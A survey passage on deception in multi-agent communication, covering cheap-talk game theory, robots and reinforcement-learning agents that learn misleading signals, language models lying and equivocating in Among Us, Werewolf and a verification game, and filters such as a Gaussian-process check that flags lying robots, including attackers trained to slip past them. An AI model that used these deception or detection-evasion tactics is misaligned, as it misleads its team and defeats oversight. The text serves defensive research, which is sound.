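Suppose a robot knows how crowded a corridor is, a number $\theta$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A second robot chooses how wide a detour to take, a number $a$. The second robot wants the detour to match the crowding. The first would like it to be wider by an amount $b$, the bias, because it wants more of the corridor for itself. Their losses are

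$$L_{\text{receiver}} = (a - \theta)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sender}} = (a - \theta - b)^2 .$$

If $b = 0.1$ and the receiver believes exact reports, a sender that sees 0.5 will report 0.6 and get the detour it wants. A receiver that expects this will subtract 0.1, the sender will then add 0.2, and so on, so no exact code can last.

A vague code can. Let the sender say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at $t$. After "low", the receiver knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and $t$, and its best action is the midpoint, $t/2$. After "high", its best action is $(1+t)/2$. A sender exactly at the boundary must have no preference between the two, or senders close to the boundary would switch words. Its ideal action, $t + b$, must therefore lie halfway between them:

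$$t + b = \frac12\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac12 - 2b .$$

With $b = 0.1$, the boundary is 0.3, and the receiver responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A sender at the boundary wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. A sender that sees 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "low". "High" covers a range more than twice as wide as "low" and is less informative, because the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does.

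No equilibrium has three messages. The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$, here 0.4, so three intervals would need a total length of at least 1.2, which exceeds the available length of 1. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that each such game has a largest possible number of messages, and that an equilibrium exists for every smaller number too. That includes an equilibrium with one message, in which the receiver learns nothing. As $b$ grows, the boundary between "low" and "high" falls, reaching zero at $b = 0.25$. At that value and above, no information passes.

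The sender's incentive to misreport also leaves the sender worse off. Its average loss is about 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium, but would be only 0.01 if it could bind itself to report the exact truth. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies senders that can bind themselves by publicly committing to a disclosure rule before they see the state. A cooperative robot has made a similar commitment if its encoder is fixed and known to everyone, but not if it can retrain that encoder.

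### Discounting, and what it costs not to

A rational receiver considers both the message the sender sent and what it would have said in every other state. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks applicants whether they would be good employees. They all say yes, so the firm learns nothing from their answers.

A frozen receiver cannot reason like this. Suppose it takes every report literally, and reports must be between 0 and 1. The sender then reports $\theta + b$, or 1 if $\theta + b$ is greater than 1. The table gives the receiver's average loss.

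| Receiver | Small conflict, $b = 0.1$ | Large conflict, $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Believes every report | 0.009 | 0.167 |
| Rational, in the most informative equilibrium | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Ignores every report | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The gullible receiver does best of all when the conflict is small, because its reports are precise and only slightly wrong. Believing becomes worse than ignoring once $b$ passes about a third, and when the conflict is large, the gullible receiver does twice as badly as one that ignores everything. The frozen team in the path-planning task was in this position and scored far below a team that had never communicated.

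The rational receiver here knows who is biased and by how much, which a robot team usually does not. If a team with an anonymous bad member discounts every message to be safe, it loses useful information from the honest members.

### Learning to talk on a circle

Crawford and Sobel's players can work out the equilibrium, but learning agents have to find a code by trial and error. According to *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021), machine-learning researchers had only negative results until 2021 for competing agents that used standard reinforcement learning. One reason to expect this, according to the survey, is that a receiver has cause to stop paying attention to a sender that serves only itself, and then neither agent learns anything from the channel.

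Noukhovitch and colleagues modified the sender-receiver game so that a single number, the angle between the two agents' targets, sets the degree of conflict. Each target is a point on a circle, with the receiver's a fixed angle further round than the sender's. The sender sees its own target and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. At 0° the agents share a target. At 180° their targets are opposite and the two losses always add up to 180, so any gain for one agent is a loss for the other.

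A receiver with no information misses either target by 90° on average. If both agents do better than this baseline, they are communicating. If one does better at the other's expense, it is manipulating the other. Showing that a message changes behaviour is not enough to tell the two apart. For example, the survey describes a training reward based on how much silencing a sender would change the other agents' behaviour, and a successful liar would score as well on it as a helpful teammate.

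The geometry shows how much the sender and receiver can communicate at each level of conflict. If the sender reveals its target exactly, the receiver's loss is zero and the sender's loss equals the bias.

| Bias | Sender's loss if it reveals everything | Compared with no information (90° each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | Both gain as much as possible |
| 45° | 45° | Both gain |
| 90° | 90° | Only the receiver gains |
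| 135° | 135° | The receiver gains and the sender loses |
| 180° | 180° | The receiver gains exactly what the sender loses |

The last two rows show that either side can manipulate the other, since a receiver can exploit a sender that reveals too much. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents with standard learning algorithms and found that they communicated in partly competitive games, in proportion to how far their interests agreed.

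Perfectly rational players should do worse than these learning agents did. In the corridor game, each interval had to be longer than the one below it. Intervals cannot keep getting longer around a circle, because the last one borders the first. So unless the bias is zero, no informative code on the circle is stable. The receiver always has a reason to shift its answers, and the sender then has a reason to change its code. The learned communication presumably lasted because both agents adjusted gradually. If so, its survival may depend on how fast each side learns, and a sender that learns much faster than its receivers could do to them what the self-interested robot did to a team that was not learning.

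### Robots that evolved misleading lights

Manipulation can also appear when no gradient passes between the agents. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of ten robots that looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. Each robot could give off a light that the others could see, but the light had no built-in meaning. Artificial evolution replaced training, so the robots that did well passed on their control systems, with small changes, to the next generation.

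The experiment varied whether the members of a colony were genetically similar or unrelated, and whether selection acted on whole colonies or on individual robots. Colony selection works like a shared reward, and individual selection works like an individual reward. Genetic similarity also aligns interests, because a robot that helps a close relative helps copies of its own genes. Floreano and colleagues ran 20 independent repetitions of each treatment, with 100 colonies in each repetition. They measured how often robots signalled near the food and near the poison to determine what the light had come to mean.

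Useful signals evolved readily among genetically similar robots and under colony selection. Signals became deceptive among unrelated robots under individual selection, and the ability to signal made those colonies perform worse.

Performance dropped even though the receivers were evolving too. A rational receiver never does worse with a channel than without one, because it can ignore the channel. These robots evidently kept responding, at least to some extent, to lights that misled them. Learning on both sides therefore doesn't guarantee that receivers will protect themselves.

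However, a light near food or poison is a far simpler signal than a learned vector, so the result does not show that the robot in the coverage task could have learned to lie without a gradient.

### Language models with something to hide

Researchers who study deception among language models usually write a goal into each model's instructions instead of training it on a private reward. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) did this with a text version of the party game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors try to kill crewmates without being identified. Each player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a model family from 2024, with a prompt that stated its role, objective and rules. After each discussion, the surviving players voted on whom to eject.

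Another language model, Gemini, classified what the players said across 1,100 games. Of the utterances it classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, vague talk that misleads but is technically true, and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. The study gives no overall rate of deception. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no crime to hide, so the classifier may partly have measured how vaguely the model playing the game speaks. Deceptive talk was more common in games with more ejections, but it did not predict who won.

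The impostors' public messages revealed very little. About 98% of them were suggestions or instructions, such as a proposal to check a room, compared with 99% for crewmates. Impostors made factual assertions more often than crewmates did (1.7% compared with 0.5%). That difference is clear across some 35,000 utterances but would hardly help a player in a single meeting.

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) used the game Werewolf to study players whose objectives don't match their roles. In the game, six villagers try to vote out two hidden werewolves, who kill one player each night. One villager, the Seer, secretly learns another player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone from attack. In each test, one player kept its role but was given a new objective, either to secure only its own survival (individualistic) or to make its own team lose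 (malevolent). The study used four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

With the original objectives, the village won about 71% of games. One individualistic member on its side lowered that win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, but the drop was statistically significant in only a few combinations. A malevolent member lowered the win rate significantly whichever village role it held. A malevolent Seer did the most damage, up to 57 points, because the others had good reason to believe it.

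Fauchard and colleagues then compared the players' private reasoning with their public statements by converting both into embeddings, vectors that lie close together when the texts are similar. The private reasoning of players with different objectives formed clearly separate groups, while their public statements overlapped. The other players' votes against the altered player changed little. When asked directly whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different objective, the unaltered players answered "none" more than 90% of the time.

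Overlapping embeddings show that the statements were similar in content and wording, not that they were equally true. The study did not measure how often players lied, but it did examine the most typical reasoning for each objective. Malevolent Seers first reported genuine findings to earn trust and then invented evidence against innocent villagers. Individualistic Seers mostly withheld information, which a filter that looks only for false statements would miss. By a rough count, 37% of their statements revealed their role or findings, compared with 53% under the original objective.

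In both games, the researchers assigned the role or objective that led to the deception. An impostor that hides a killing is playing the game properly. The self-interested robot had no such role and learned to mislead through its reward. The evolved robots are more like it. The altered players in Werewolf fall in between, because the researchers chose the players' goals and the models worked out what to say. These games are good evidence that a language model can mislead others when its goal calls for it, but much weaker evidence that a model in an ordinary team would start to do so. The models' parameters also stayed the same from game to game, so the models could not refine their lies against particular receivers over millions of steps, as the self-interested robot did.

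### When the receiver can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theory about strategic messages assumes either that the receiver can verify nothing, as in cheap talk, or that the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game called MixTalk for cases between these extremes, such as a job application where the employer can check the applicant's employment record but not their claim to be a good teammate.

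The sender, a language model, is given 12 or 24 facts about an applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which to state, takes a small penalty for each claim, and may lie. The receiver, another model, must estimate every fact. Only half the facts can be checked, each check carries a penalty, and the receiver can make only two to eight checks per round. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. The conflict is partial because the sender gains from accurate estimates of some facts and high estimates of others.

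Mahmud and colleagues tested the effect of verification by replaying the game under both extremes with one pair, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could not check them, the sender lied much more about all kinds of facts. When the receiver automatically saw the truth of anything the sender stated, the sender largely stopped lying about checkable facts and instead left out the unfavourable ones. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks, less accurate in the mixed game, and least accurate with no checks. As checking became weaker, the receiver also became more likely to reject true claims, which made honest messages less useful.

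The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the cheap-talk version made claims free as well as unchecked, so some of the extra lying may have come from claims being free. The direction of the result still agrees with the theory, and the shift from lying to omission is what a sender should choose when only false statements can be punished.

Lying did not help senders much in the mixed game. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims that the study's measures detected and averaged 0.46 as a sender, while the two best senders, which both lied regularly, averaged 0.52. GPT-4.1 mini was also by far the worst receiver of the five models tested, so its lower score may reflect weaker play more than honesty. Limited checking can thus remove much of the reward for lying, provided the sender cannot tell which claims the receiver will check and loses enough when a check exposes a lie.

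## Checking messages against what neighbours should see

A robot can rarely verify a message directly, but it can often compare it with messages from other neighbours. Suppose two neighbours report an open room and a third, standing between them, reports a wall. At least one of them is wrong, most likely the third. In 2020, Mitchell and colleagues used this idea to build a filter for learned messages. Each receiver checks how well each message fits the others, given the senders' positions, and uses this to estimate the probability that the sender is truthful. It then multiplies the message by that probability, called a confidence weight.

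The filter uses only the messages that arrive at one instant, without each sender's earlier reports or movement. It also requires the receiver to have its neighbours' positions. The robots do not relay messages, so a receiver always gets each neighbour's message separately rather than summed with others.

### Messages with a stated uncertainty

An encoder trained only by reward can use the numbers in its messages in any way that helps the team, so a receiver can't easily tell what a normal message looks like. Mitchell and colleagues therefore trained the encoder as part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress data without any reward. The encoder turns an observation into a few hidden features, and a decoder learns to rebuild the observation from them. The encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, and the robot sends both. For example,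 a message might give feature 3 a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Training, not a person, determines what each feature describes.

Training minimises

$$R + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P),$$

where $R$ is the error in rebuilding the observation and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. $Q$ is the distribution in the message, and $P$ is the distribution the model expects before it has any observation. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. In an ordinary VAE, $P$ treats every observation separately. Mitchell and colleagues replaced it with a distribution that covers all the robots in a neighbourhood together.

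### How neighbouring views go together

The joint distribution is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Here each function goes from a position on the floor to the features a robot would report there. For any few positions, the GP gives a joint normal distribution of the features at all of them. With two robots it is

$$P(\mathbf{Z} \mid \mathbf{X}) = \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, K), \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma \mathbf{I} & \mathbf{c}_{12}^{\mathsf T} \\ \mathbf{c}_{12} & \gamma \mathbf{I} \end{pmatrix}.$$

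$\mathbf{Z}$ holds the features and $\mathbf{X}$ the positions. The number $\gamma$ is the variance of each feature for one robot alone, and $\mathbf{c}_{12}$ holds the covariances between one robot's features and the other's. A neural network computes $\mathbf{c}_{12}$ from the relative position of the two robots. It can learn that nearby robots report similar things, and also how different features are related. For instance, a feature describing the right edge of one robot's view may correlate with a different feature describing the left edge of its neighbour's.

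For example, two nearby robots, A and B, might each report a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between their values. If A reports 1, the model predicts that B will report about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A report of −1 from B would be ordinary by itself, but it is more than four standard deviations from this prediction. If the robots are far apart and the correlation is only 0.1, the same report is about one standard deviation from the predicted value, so it isn't suspicious. A range check can't distinguish these two cases.

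The network guarantees a mathematically valid covariance table only for pairs of robots. For larger groups, Mitchell and colleagues relied on training to produce valid tables, and it did so except for occasional failures early on. A Gaussian process's computation time grows as the cube of the number of robots compared, but each receiver compares only its own neighbours.

### Working out who is lying

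The receiver considers three hypotheses about each sender. If the sender is truthful, its features should correlate with its neighbours' as their positions imply. If it is telling a plausible lie, it describes a scene that some robot might well see but that is unrelated to its actual surroundings, so its features follow the usual distribution for a single robot, independent of everyone else's. If it is telling an implausible lie, it may send any values, which the model represents with a very wide, almost flat distribution. The receiver uses this third hypothesis to catch messages like the 9 in the corridor example.

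For the two close robots, B's report of −1 is about 3,500 times more likely if B is telling a plausible lie than if it is telling the truth. But a lie by A would explain the conflict equally well, so we can't tell from two reports which robot is lying, though a third report may help.

The receiver therefore compares hypotheses about the whole neighbourhood. Each such hypothesis, $h$, labels every agent truthful, plausibly lying or implausibly lying. (The neighbourhood includes the receiver, so its own observation can also come under suspicion.) The log-likelihood of $h$ is approximately

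$$\log P(\mathbf{O} \mid \mathbf{X}, h) \approx -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\mathbf{Z} \mid \mathbf{O}) \,\|\, P(\mathbf{Z} \mid \mathbf{X}, h)\big) + C,$$

where $\mathbf{O}$ stands for the observations behind the messages and $C$ is the same for every hypothesis. A hypothesis scores well when the messages are close to what it predicts. The approximation leaves out a term that should be roughly equal for all hypotheses, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is less certain for implausible lies. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a prior $P(h)$, the probability of $h$ before any message arrives:

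$$P(h \mid \mathbf{O}, \mathbf{X}) = \frac{P(\mathbf{O} \mid \mathbf{X}, h)\, P(h)}{\sum_{\rho} P(\mathbf{O} \mid \mathbf{X}, \rho)\, P(\rho)}, \qquad c_i(j) = \sum_{h:\, j \text{ truthful}} P(h \mid \mathbf{O}, \mathbf{X}).$$

The confidence weight $c_i(j)$ that receiver $i$ gives to sender $j$ is the total probability of all the hypotheses in which $j$ is truthful. (The paper prints the denominator of Bayes' rule with the sum inside an exponential, which must be a slip, since the probabilities would not add up to one.)

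Suppose a receiver hears from A, B and C and assumes that at most one of them is lying. A and B report an open room, and C reports a wall.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Probability after the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.0085 | 0.140 |
| A lies | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.017 |
| B lies | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.017 |
| C lies | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.826 |

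A lie by A explains the messages only slightly better than everyone being honest, because B and C would still disagree. C's weight is the sum of the first three probabilities, about 0.17. A and B each get about 0.98.

A designer can tune the filter with two numbers, one for each kind of lie. Each is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier truth is than that kind of lie. In this example, truth is 17 times likelier than a lie by a given robot, so the number is about 2.8. Higher numbers make the receiver slower to suspect anyone.

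The weight then goes into the GNN's sum:

$$\mathbf{f}_i = \sigma\Big(\mathbf{h}_0(\mathbf{z}_i) + \sum_{j} c_i(j)\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_i||\mathcal{N}_j|}}\, \mathbf{h}_1(\mathbf{z}_j)\Big).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_j$ is a random draw from the distribution in $j$'s message, $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ are learned linear maps, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the square root adjusts for the sizes of the two neighbourhoods. A message with a weight of 1 counts as usual, and one with a weight of 0 is ignored. The receiver computes this weight, whereas in TarMAC the sender wrote the signature that determined it. However, the sender still chooses the uncertainty it states, and the method checks only crudely for implausible precision.

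### Aeroplanes and cars

In the first experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, six stationary agents had to decide whether a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection showed an aeroplane or a car. Each agent saw a 9 by 9 pixel patch of the 32 by 32 pixel picture, about 8% of it. All the agents could exchange messages. The experimenters trained the GNN and the policy on 10,000 images without the filter, then added it for tests on 2,000 other images.

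The bad agent was hostile rather than self-interested. It took the message an honest agent would have sent and passed it through a network trained to make the other agents' answers worse. Early training penalised the attacker for straying far from the honest message, so that the filter would not block every message the attacker sent.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the GP filter with two simpler ones. One dropped any message whose overall size exceeded a threshold. The other used the same probabilities as the GP filter but judged each message without comparing neighbours. They tuned all three to give honest agents similar average weights (0.9 for the GP filter). The table shows the share of correct answers.

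| Filter | No bad agent | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | – |
| Size threshold | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 | – |
| Each message separately | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.733 | – | 0.540 |
| GP comparison | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so a single naive attacker made the team's messages worthless. Every filter stopped this attacker, but they differed against the cautious attacker, which keeps its messages within the normal range. The size threshold gave it an average weight of 1.00, the same as having no filter. Checking each message separately also fails, because an attacker that knows about this check only has to keep each message normal. The cautious attacker against the GP filter was therefore also the omniscient attacker against the separate check. Only a comparison between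 neighbours brought the team close to its normal score.

The faulty agent did little harm even without filtering. The GP filter detected it reliably, whereas the simpler filters gave it average weights of about 0.95, but accuracy hardly changed. This is presumably because a filter can remove a broken agent's message but can't restore that agent's missing part of the picture.

Mitchell and colleagues also measured loss, which rises steeply when the agents are confidently wrong. The honest team's loss was 0.508. Without a filter, the naive attack added 2.934, an increase of 578%. (The paper's discussion gives the increase as at least 678%, but 678% is the new loss as a percentage of the old one.) The GP filter removed 99.7% of the extra loss from the naive attack and 97.5% of that from the cautious one.

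The GP filter removed only 15% of the damage done by the omniscient attacker, reducing it from 0.174 to 0.148. This understates the filter's benefit, because the attacker had to use a weaker attack to get past it. With no filter, the attacker would have used the naive attack, which did about 20 times as much damage. Even with the filter, the team lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

An attack tuned to one filter may work less well against another. The omniscient attack on the GP filter added only 0.106 to the loss when the team used the separate check instead. Keeping the filter secret therefore helps somewhat, although a member that turns against the team will probably know which filter the team uses.

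### More liars than the filter allows

The receiver must decide beforehand how many liars to consider. Mitchell and colleagues tested this choice with eight agents, up to three of them cautious attackers.

| Actual liars | Assumed maximum 1 | Assumed maximum 2 | Assumed maximum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.746 | 0.751 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.707 |

With three liars and an assumed maximum of one, accuracy fell to 0.522, hardly better than guessing. The definition of the weights explains why. Since $1 - c_i(j)$ is the probability that $j$ is lying, adding it up over all the senders gives the expected number of liars, which cannot exceed the assumed maximum:

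$$\sum_j \big(1 - c_i(j)\big) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of liars}] \le F_{\max}.$$

If $F_{\max} = 1$, the filter can remove at most one unit of weight in total. Three liars start with three units, so they keep at least two between them, however obvious their lies are.

Overestimating the number of liars lowers accuracy much less than underestimating it. With one liar present, raising the assumed maximum from one to three lowered accuracy from 0.768 to 0.751. It also increases the computation, since eight agents give 17 hypotheses with at most one liar and 577 with at most three.

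Mitchell and colleagues report no tests with liars that coordinate, which would be a harder case. Their model treats every plausible lie as unrelated to the others, so robots that describe the same imaginary room would support each other as honest robots do. An honest majority in the whole team may not help a receiver if two of its three neighbours are lying.

A method in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) coped with more attackers by judging the robots together with the objects they report. When 40% to 50% of the robots were adversarial, 89.1% of the robots it accepted were honest, and it accepted 85.9% of the honest ones. If it had accepted every robot, only 50% to 60% of them would have been honest.

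### The coverage task with a filter

For their second experiment, Mitchell and colleagues returned to the floor-covering task in which a self-interested robot had learned to mislead its team. Each of the six robots could see an area of 16 by 16 cells and had a communication range of 16. The researchers replaced the encoder with the VAE, trained it on observations recorded from a working team, and then trained the cooperative policy from scratch with the VAE fixed.

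They measured the area covered at step 58, when six perfect robots would have finished, and at step 345, when one perfect robot would have finished alone. All figures are percentages of the free floor, averaged over runs.

| Condition | Whole team, step 58 | Average cooperative robot, step 345 | Self-interested robot, step 345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 44.7 | 16.0 | – |
| Honest team, no messages | 45.9 | 16.3 | – |
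| Honest team, no filter | 71.9 | 16.4 | – |
| Honest team, GP filter | 70.4 | 16.4 | – |
| Honest team, median | 50.9 | 16.4 | – |
| Naive liar, no filter | 44.5 | 10.0 | 43.1 |
| Naive liar, GP filter | 64.9 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Naive liar, median | 55.9 | 14.4 | 26.3 |
| Omniscient liar, no filter | 52.6 | 12.5 | 34.7 |
| Omniscient liar, GP filter | 56.5 | 13.4 | 31.0 |

Unlike the totals in the original experiment, these results show whether the lies slowed the team down. At step 58, a team with a naive liar had covered 44.5% of the floor, about as much as robots that wander at random. By step 345, even the random robots had covered nearly everything, so the early measurement is much more useful.

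With the filter on, coverage at step 58 rose to 64.9%. The self-interested robot went from covering more than four times as much as its average teammate to covering less. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the gap below 70.4% to that robot's own poor performance, and the results mostly support this explanation. By step 58, its teammates had each covered 11.3% of the floor, close to the 11.7% in an honest team, while it had covered only 8.6%. The robot had trained in a team that believed its messages, and perhaps never learned to do well without misleading anyone.

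The omniscient liar, which trained against the filter, still did serious harm. The team reached 56.5%, about a fifth less than an honest team, and the liar collected more than twice as much as its average teammate. Without a filter, the naive attack had reduced the team's performance by 37%, so the filter cut the damage from the strongest attack by nearly half.

That may be too favourable. During the attacker's training, the experimenters computed its weight as if every robot could hear every other. This made lying harder than in the tests, where robots heard only those within range. They also penalised the attacker for straying far from the honest message. Mitchell and colleagues present the harder training as a point in the filter's favour, but an attacker isn't fully omniscient if it trains against a stricter filter than the one it will face. An attacker trained on the actual network of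 links might have done more harm.

### What the median costs an honest team

Replacing the sum with a median reduced an honest team's coverage at step 58 from 71.9% to 50.9%. A team without messages reached 45.9%, so the median kept only about a fifth of the benefit of communicating. Mitchell and colleagues say this is because the median discards most honest messages along with the false ones. The GP filter reduced the honest team's coverage by 1.5 percentage points.

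However, the experimenters put the median into a team trained with a sum and did not retrain it. The GNN layer divides each message by a factor that grows with the size of the neighbourhood, then adds the results. If the median simply replaced the sum in that formula, it would pick one of these reduced values, and the policy would receive much smaller numbers than it had trained on. A team trained with a median from the start might therefore lose less. The test gives good reason not to add a median to a trained team, but it is weaker evidence against training a team with one.

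The median did offer some protection. Against a naive liar trained to exploit it, the team covered 55.9%, more than with no filter. Oddly, this was also more than the honest team covered with the median. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the self-interested robot had adapted to the median by covering cells greedily, which makes sense when messages carry so little information.

### Lies that a harmless filter must let through

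Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can reliably catch every liar while leaving honest teams practically unharmed, because a capable enough liar can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to.

A short calculation shows how tight this limit is. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest messages, given everything else the receiver knows, and $Q$ the distribution of a liar's messages. Whatever set of messages $S$ the filter rejects,

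$$Q(S) \le P(S) + d(P, Q),$$

where $d(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set. If a filter rejects 1% of honest messages and the distance is 0.04, it rejects at most 5% of the lies. If the distributions are identical, it rejects lies exactly as often as it rejects the truth. More computing power does not help, because the limit applies to every possible filter that uses the same information.

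The harm a liar can do under this limit depends on what its neighbours can see. To get past the GP filter, its message has to agree with their reports wherever those overlap with its own or let the receiver predict what it should say. It can still lie about what only it can see, which is the most valuable part of the message when an agent is honest.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend judging a filter by the strongest attack that gets past it. Newer methods have the same problem. In *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, attackers that lied conservatively were almost undetectable. Of the robots the method accepted, 86.5% were honest, compared with 85.1% when it accepted everyone. Against aggressive attackers the figure was 98.8%, because their reports clashed with other robots' reports. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers parameters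 shared during training, notes that false values within the accepted range can still bias the whole team. To counter this, it compares copies of the same update relayed by different neighbours, which can expose tampering on a link but would not expose a sender that gives everyone the same false update.

One way past the limit is to give the receiver evidence from outside the message. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) use uncertain indications of trust from the physical radio channel, and a parameter sets how much confidence to place in them over time. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the other robots can still coordinate however many malicious robots there are, although the designer has to trade near-optimal coordination against speed. Such evidence may do little against a properly identified team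 member with a selfish reward, since its radio signal could be entirely normal.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) tested separate trust evidence on three real robots that built a map together by exchanging neural networks. An attacker replaced the messages on one robot's outgoing links with a network trained on an altered scene. This network was hard to distinguish from an honest one by examining its numbers. Without protection, the shared map gained nonexistent objects and lost some real ones. With a defence based on samples of trust evidence, all the honest robots excluded the malicious messages.

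### A true report that nobody can confirm

The GP filter can also suppress an honest robot's messages. If C really sees something its neighbours cannot, such as a fire, how the filter treats its message depends on where C is.

If C is far from A and B, its observations are uncorrelated with theirs under the model, so C's message is equally likely whether it is a true report or a plausible lie. The messages therefore provide no evidence against C. With the priors from the earlier example, and A and B agreeing so well that neither is suspect, C's weight is $0.85/(0.85 + 0.05)$, or about 0.94. Its teammates believe the fire warning, but they would give it the same weight if C had invented the fire.

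The filter can penalise a true report if C stands close to A and B but sees something they can't, for example from a corner where only it can see down the passage. The GP computes the expected correlation from relative position alone, so it ignores any wall between two views. It therefore predicts that C will see much the same as its neighbours, and C's true report conflicts with theirs just as a lie would. With the likelihoods in the table, C's weight is again 0.17. A robot reporting the only fire in the building would lose most of its influence when the others most need its message.

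The designer can soften this by raising the prior for honesty. If the prior makes C 17 times more likely to be truthful than lying, C's weight falls below one half only when the messages are more than about 17 times as likely under a lie as under the truth. A higher prior protects more messages that are true but unusual, but it also lets through more lies, and the calculation does not determine which mistake is worse.

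Neither experiment tests this case separately. In the coverage task, the robots' views overlap heavily (two robots four cells apart in a straight line share three quarters of what they see), and there are no rare events that only one robot can report. The honest team's small loss shows that the filter rarely spoils ordinary messages in that task, but it is not good evidence of how the filter would affect a team searching for one unusual thing.

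### Adding behaviour and history

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a receiver could narrow an omniscient liar's options by checking whether a sender acts as if its own reports were true, and by remembering earlier messages.

Robots can check each other's behaviour against their messages because all cooperative robots share a known policy. If a self-interested robot reports a room as already covered and then goes in to cover it, its movement contradicts its report. Suppose a robot with the view that C claims would turn left 20% of the time, while a robot with C's true view would turn left 80% of the time. Each left turn is then four times more likely if C is lying. If truth was 17 times more likely to begin with, one left turn lowers C's weight only to 0.81. Five left turns lower it to below 0.02, if each counts as independent evidence. Checking is harder in practice because an honest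 robot's choice also depends on messages from others, which the observer may not have received.

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) detects antagonistic robots by their motion in a coverage task. It identified at least 80% of each type of antagonist tested, with fewer than 5% false alarms. It looks for abnormal movement but does not compare a robot's movement with its claims, the check Mitchell and colleagues had suggested.

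Most methods that use history have appeared outside GNN-based robot teams. *DGTEN* (2025) uses a GNN to track how trust changes over time, but it rates the members of a network, not the content of messages between robots. *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) comes closer. It adds a filter to three simulated drones that broadcast their positions and had already learned to fly in a V formation. The filter learned from 100 honest flights what normal reports look like, and it flagged reports that fell in unusually sparse regions of that data.

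Changes in a drone's reports from one step to the next were alone enough to detect faults with an F1 score of 0.997 out of 1, where F1 combines missed faults and false alarms. Comparing drones with each other at a single moment scored only 0.623. This is weak evidence against the GP filter, because the comparison used plain differences between reports and did not model how they should vary with position. The faults were also simple (added noise, a constant offset and frozen values). Rudzītis and Chiumento did not test attackers that imitate normal reports, and an attacker that changed its reports slowly enough could leave a smooth history.

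Even with nearly perfect detection, the average error in the formation fell by only 6.8%. The improvement was 9.5% for noise, 6.8% for offsets and 3.8% for frozen messages. When the filter flagged a report, the drone used an average of recent reports instead, which is a poor estimate of where a moving teammate is now. Each drone also knew its own position and target, so it may not have needed the others' reports much.

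## Detecting, repairing and discounting suspect messages

The Gaussian process filter relies on each neighbour's position and on a model of how observations from nearby positions are correlated. A designer without such a model can instead train a filter on examples of honest and altered messages. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to detect altered messages and another to restore them. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) leaves messages unchanged and trains each receiver to give doubtful ones less influence over its decision. Each defence worked well against the attackers its designers had built, but did much worse in later tests by other researchers.

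### Restoring an altered message

In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, the attacker takes over one agent at random and changes only its messages. The agent otherwise acts as before, so its actions don't reveal the attack. A small network learns by trial and error to change the messages in whatever way most lowers the team's return, with a slight penalty for straying far from the honest message. It has no access to the teammates' networks, but it learns from the team's reward.

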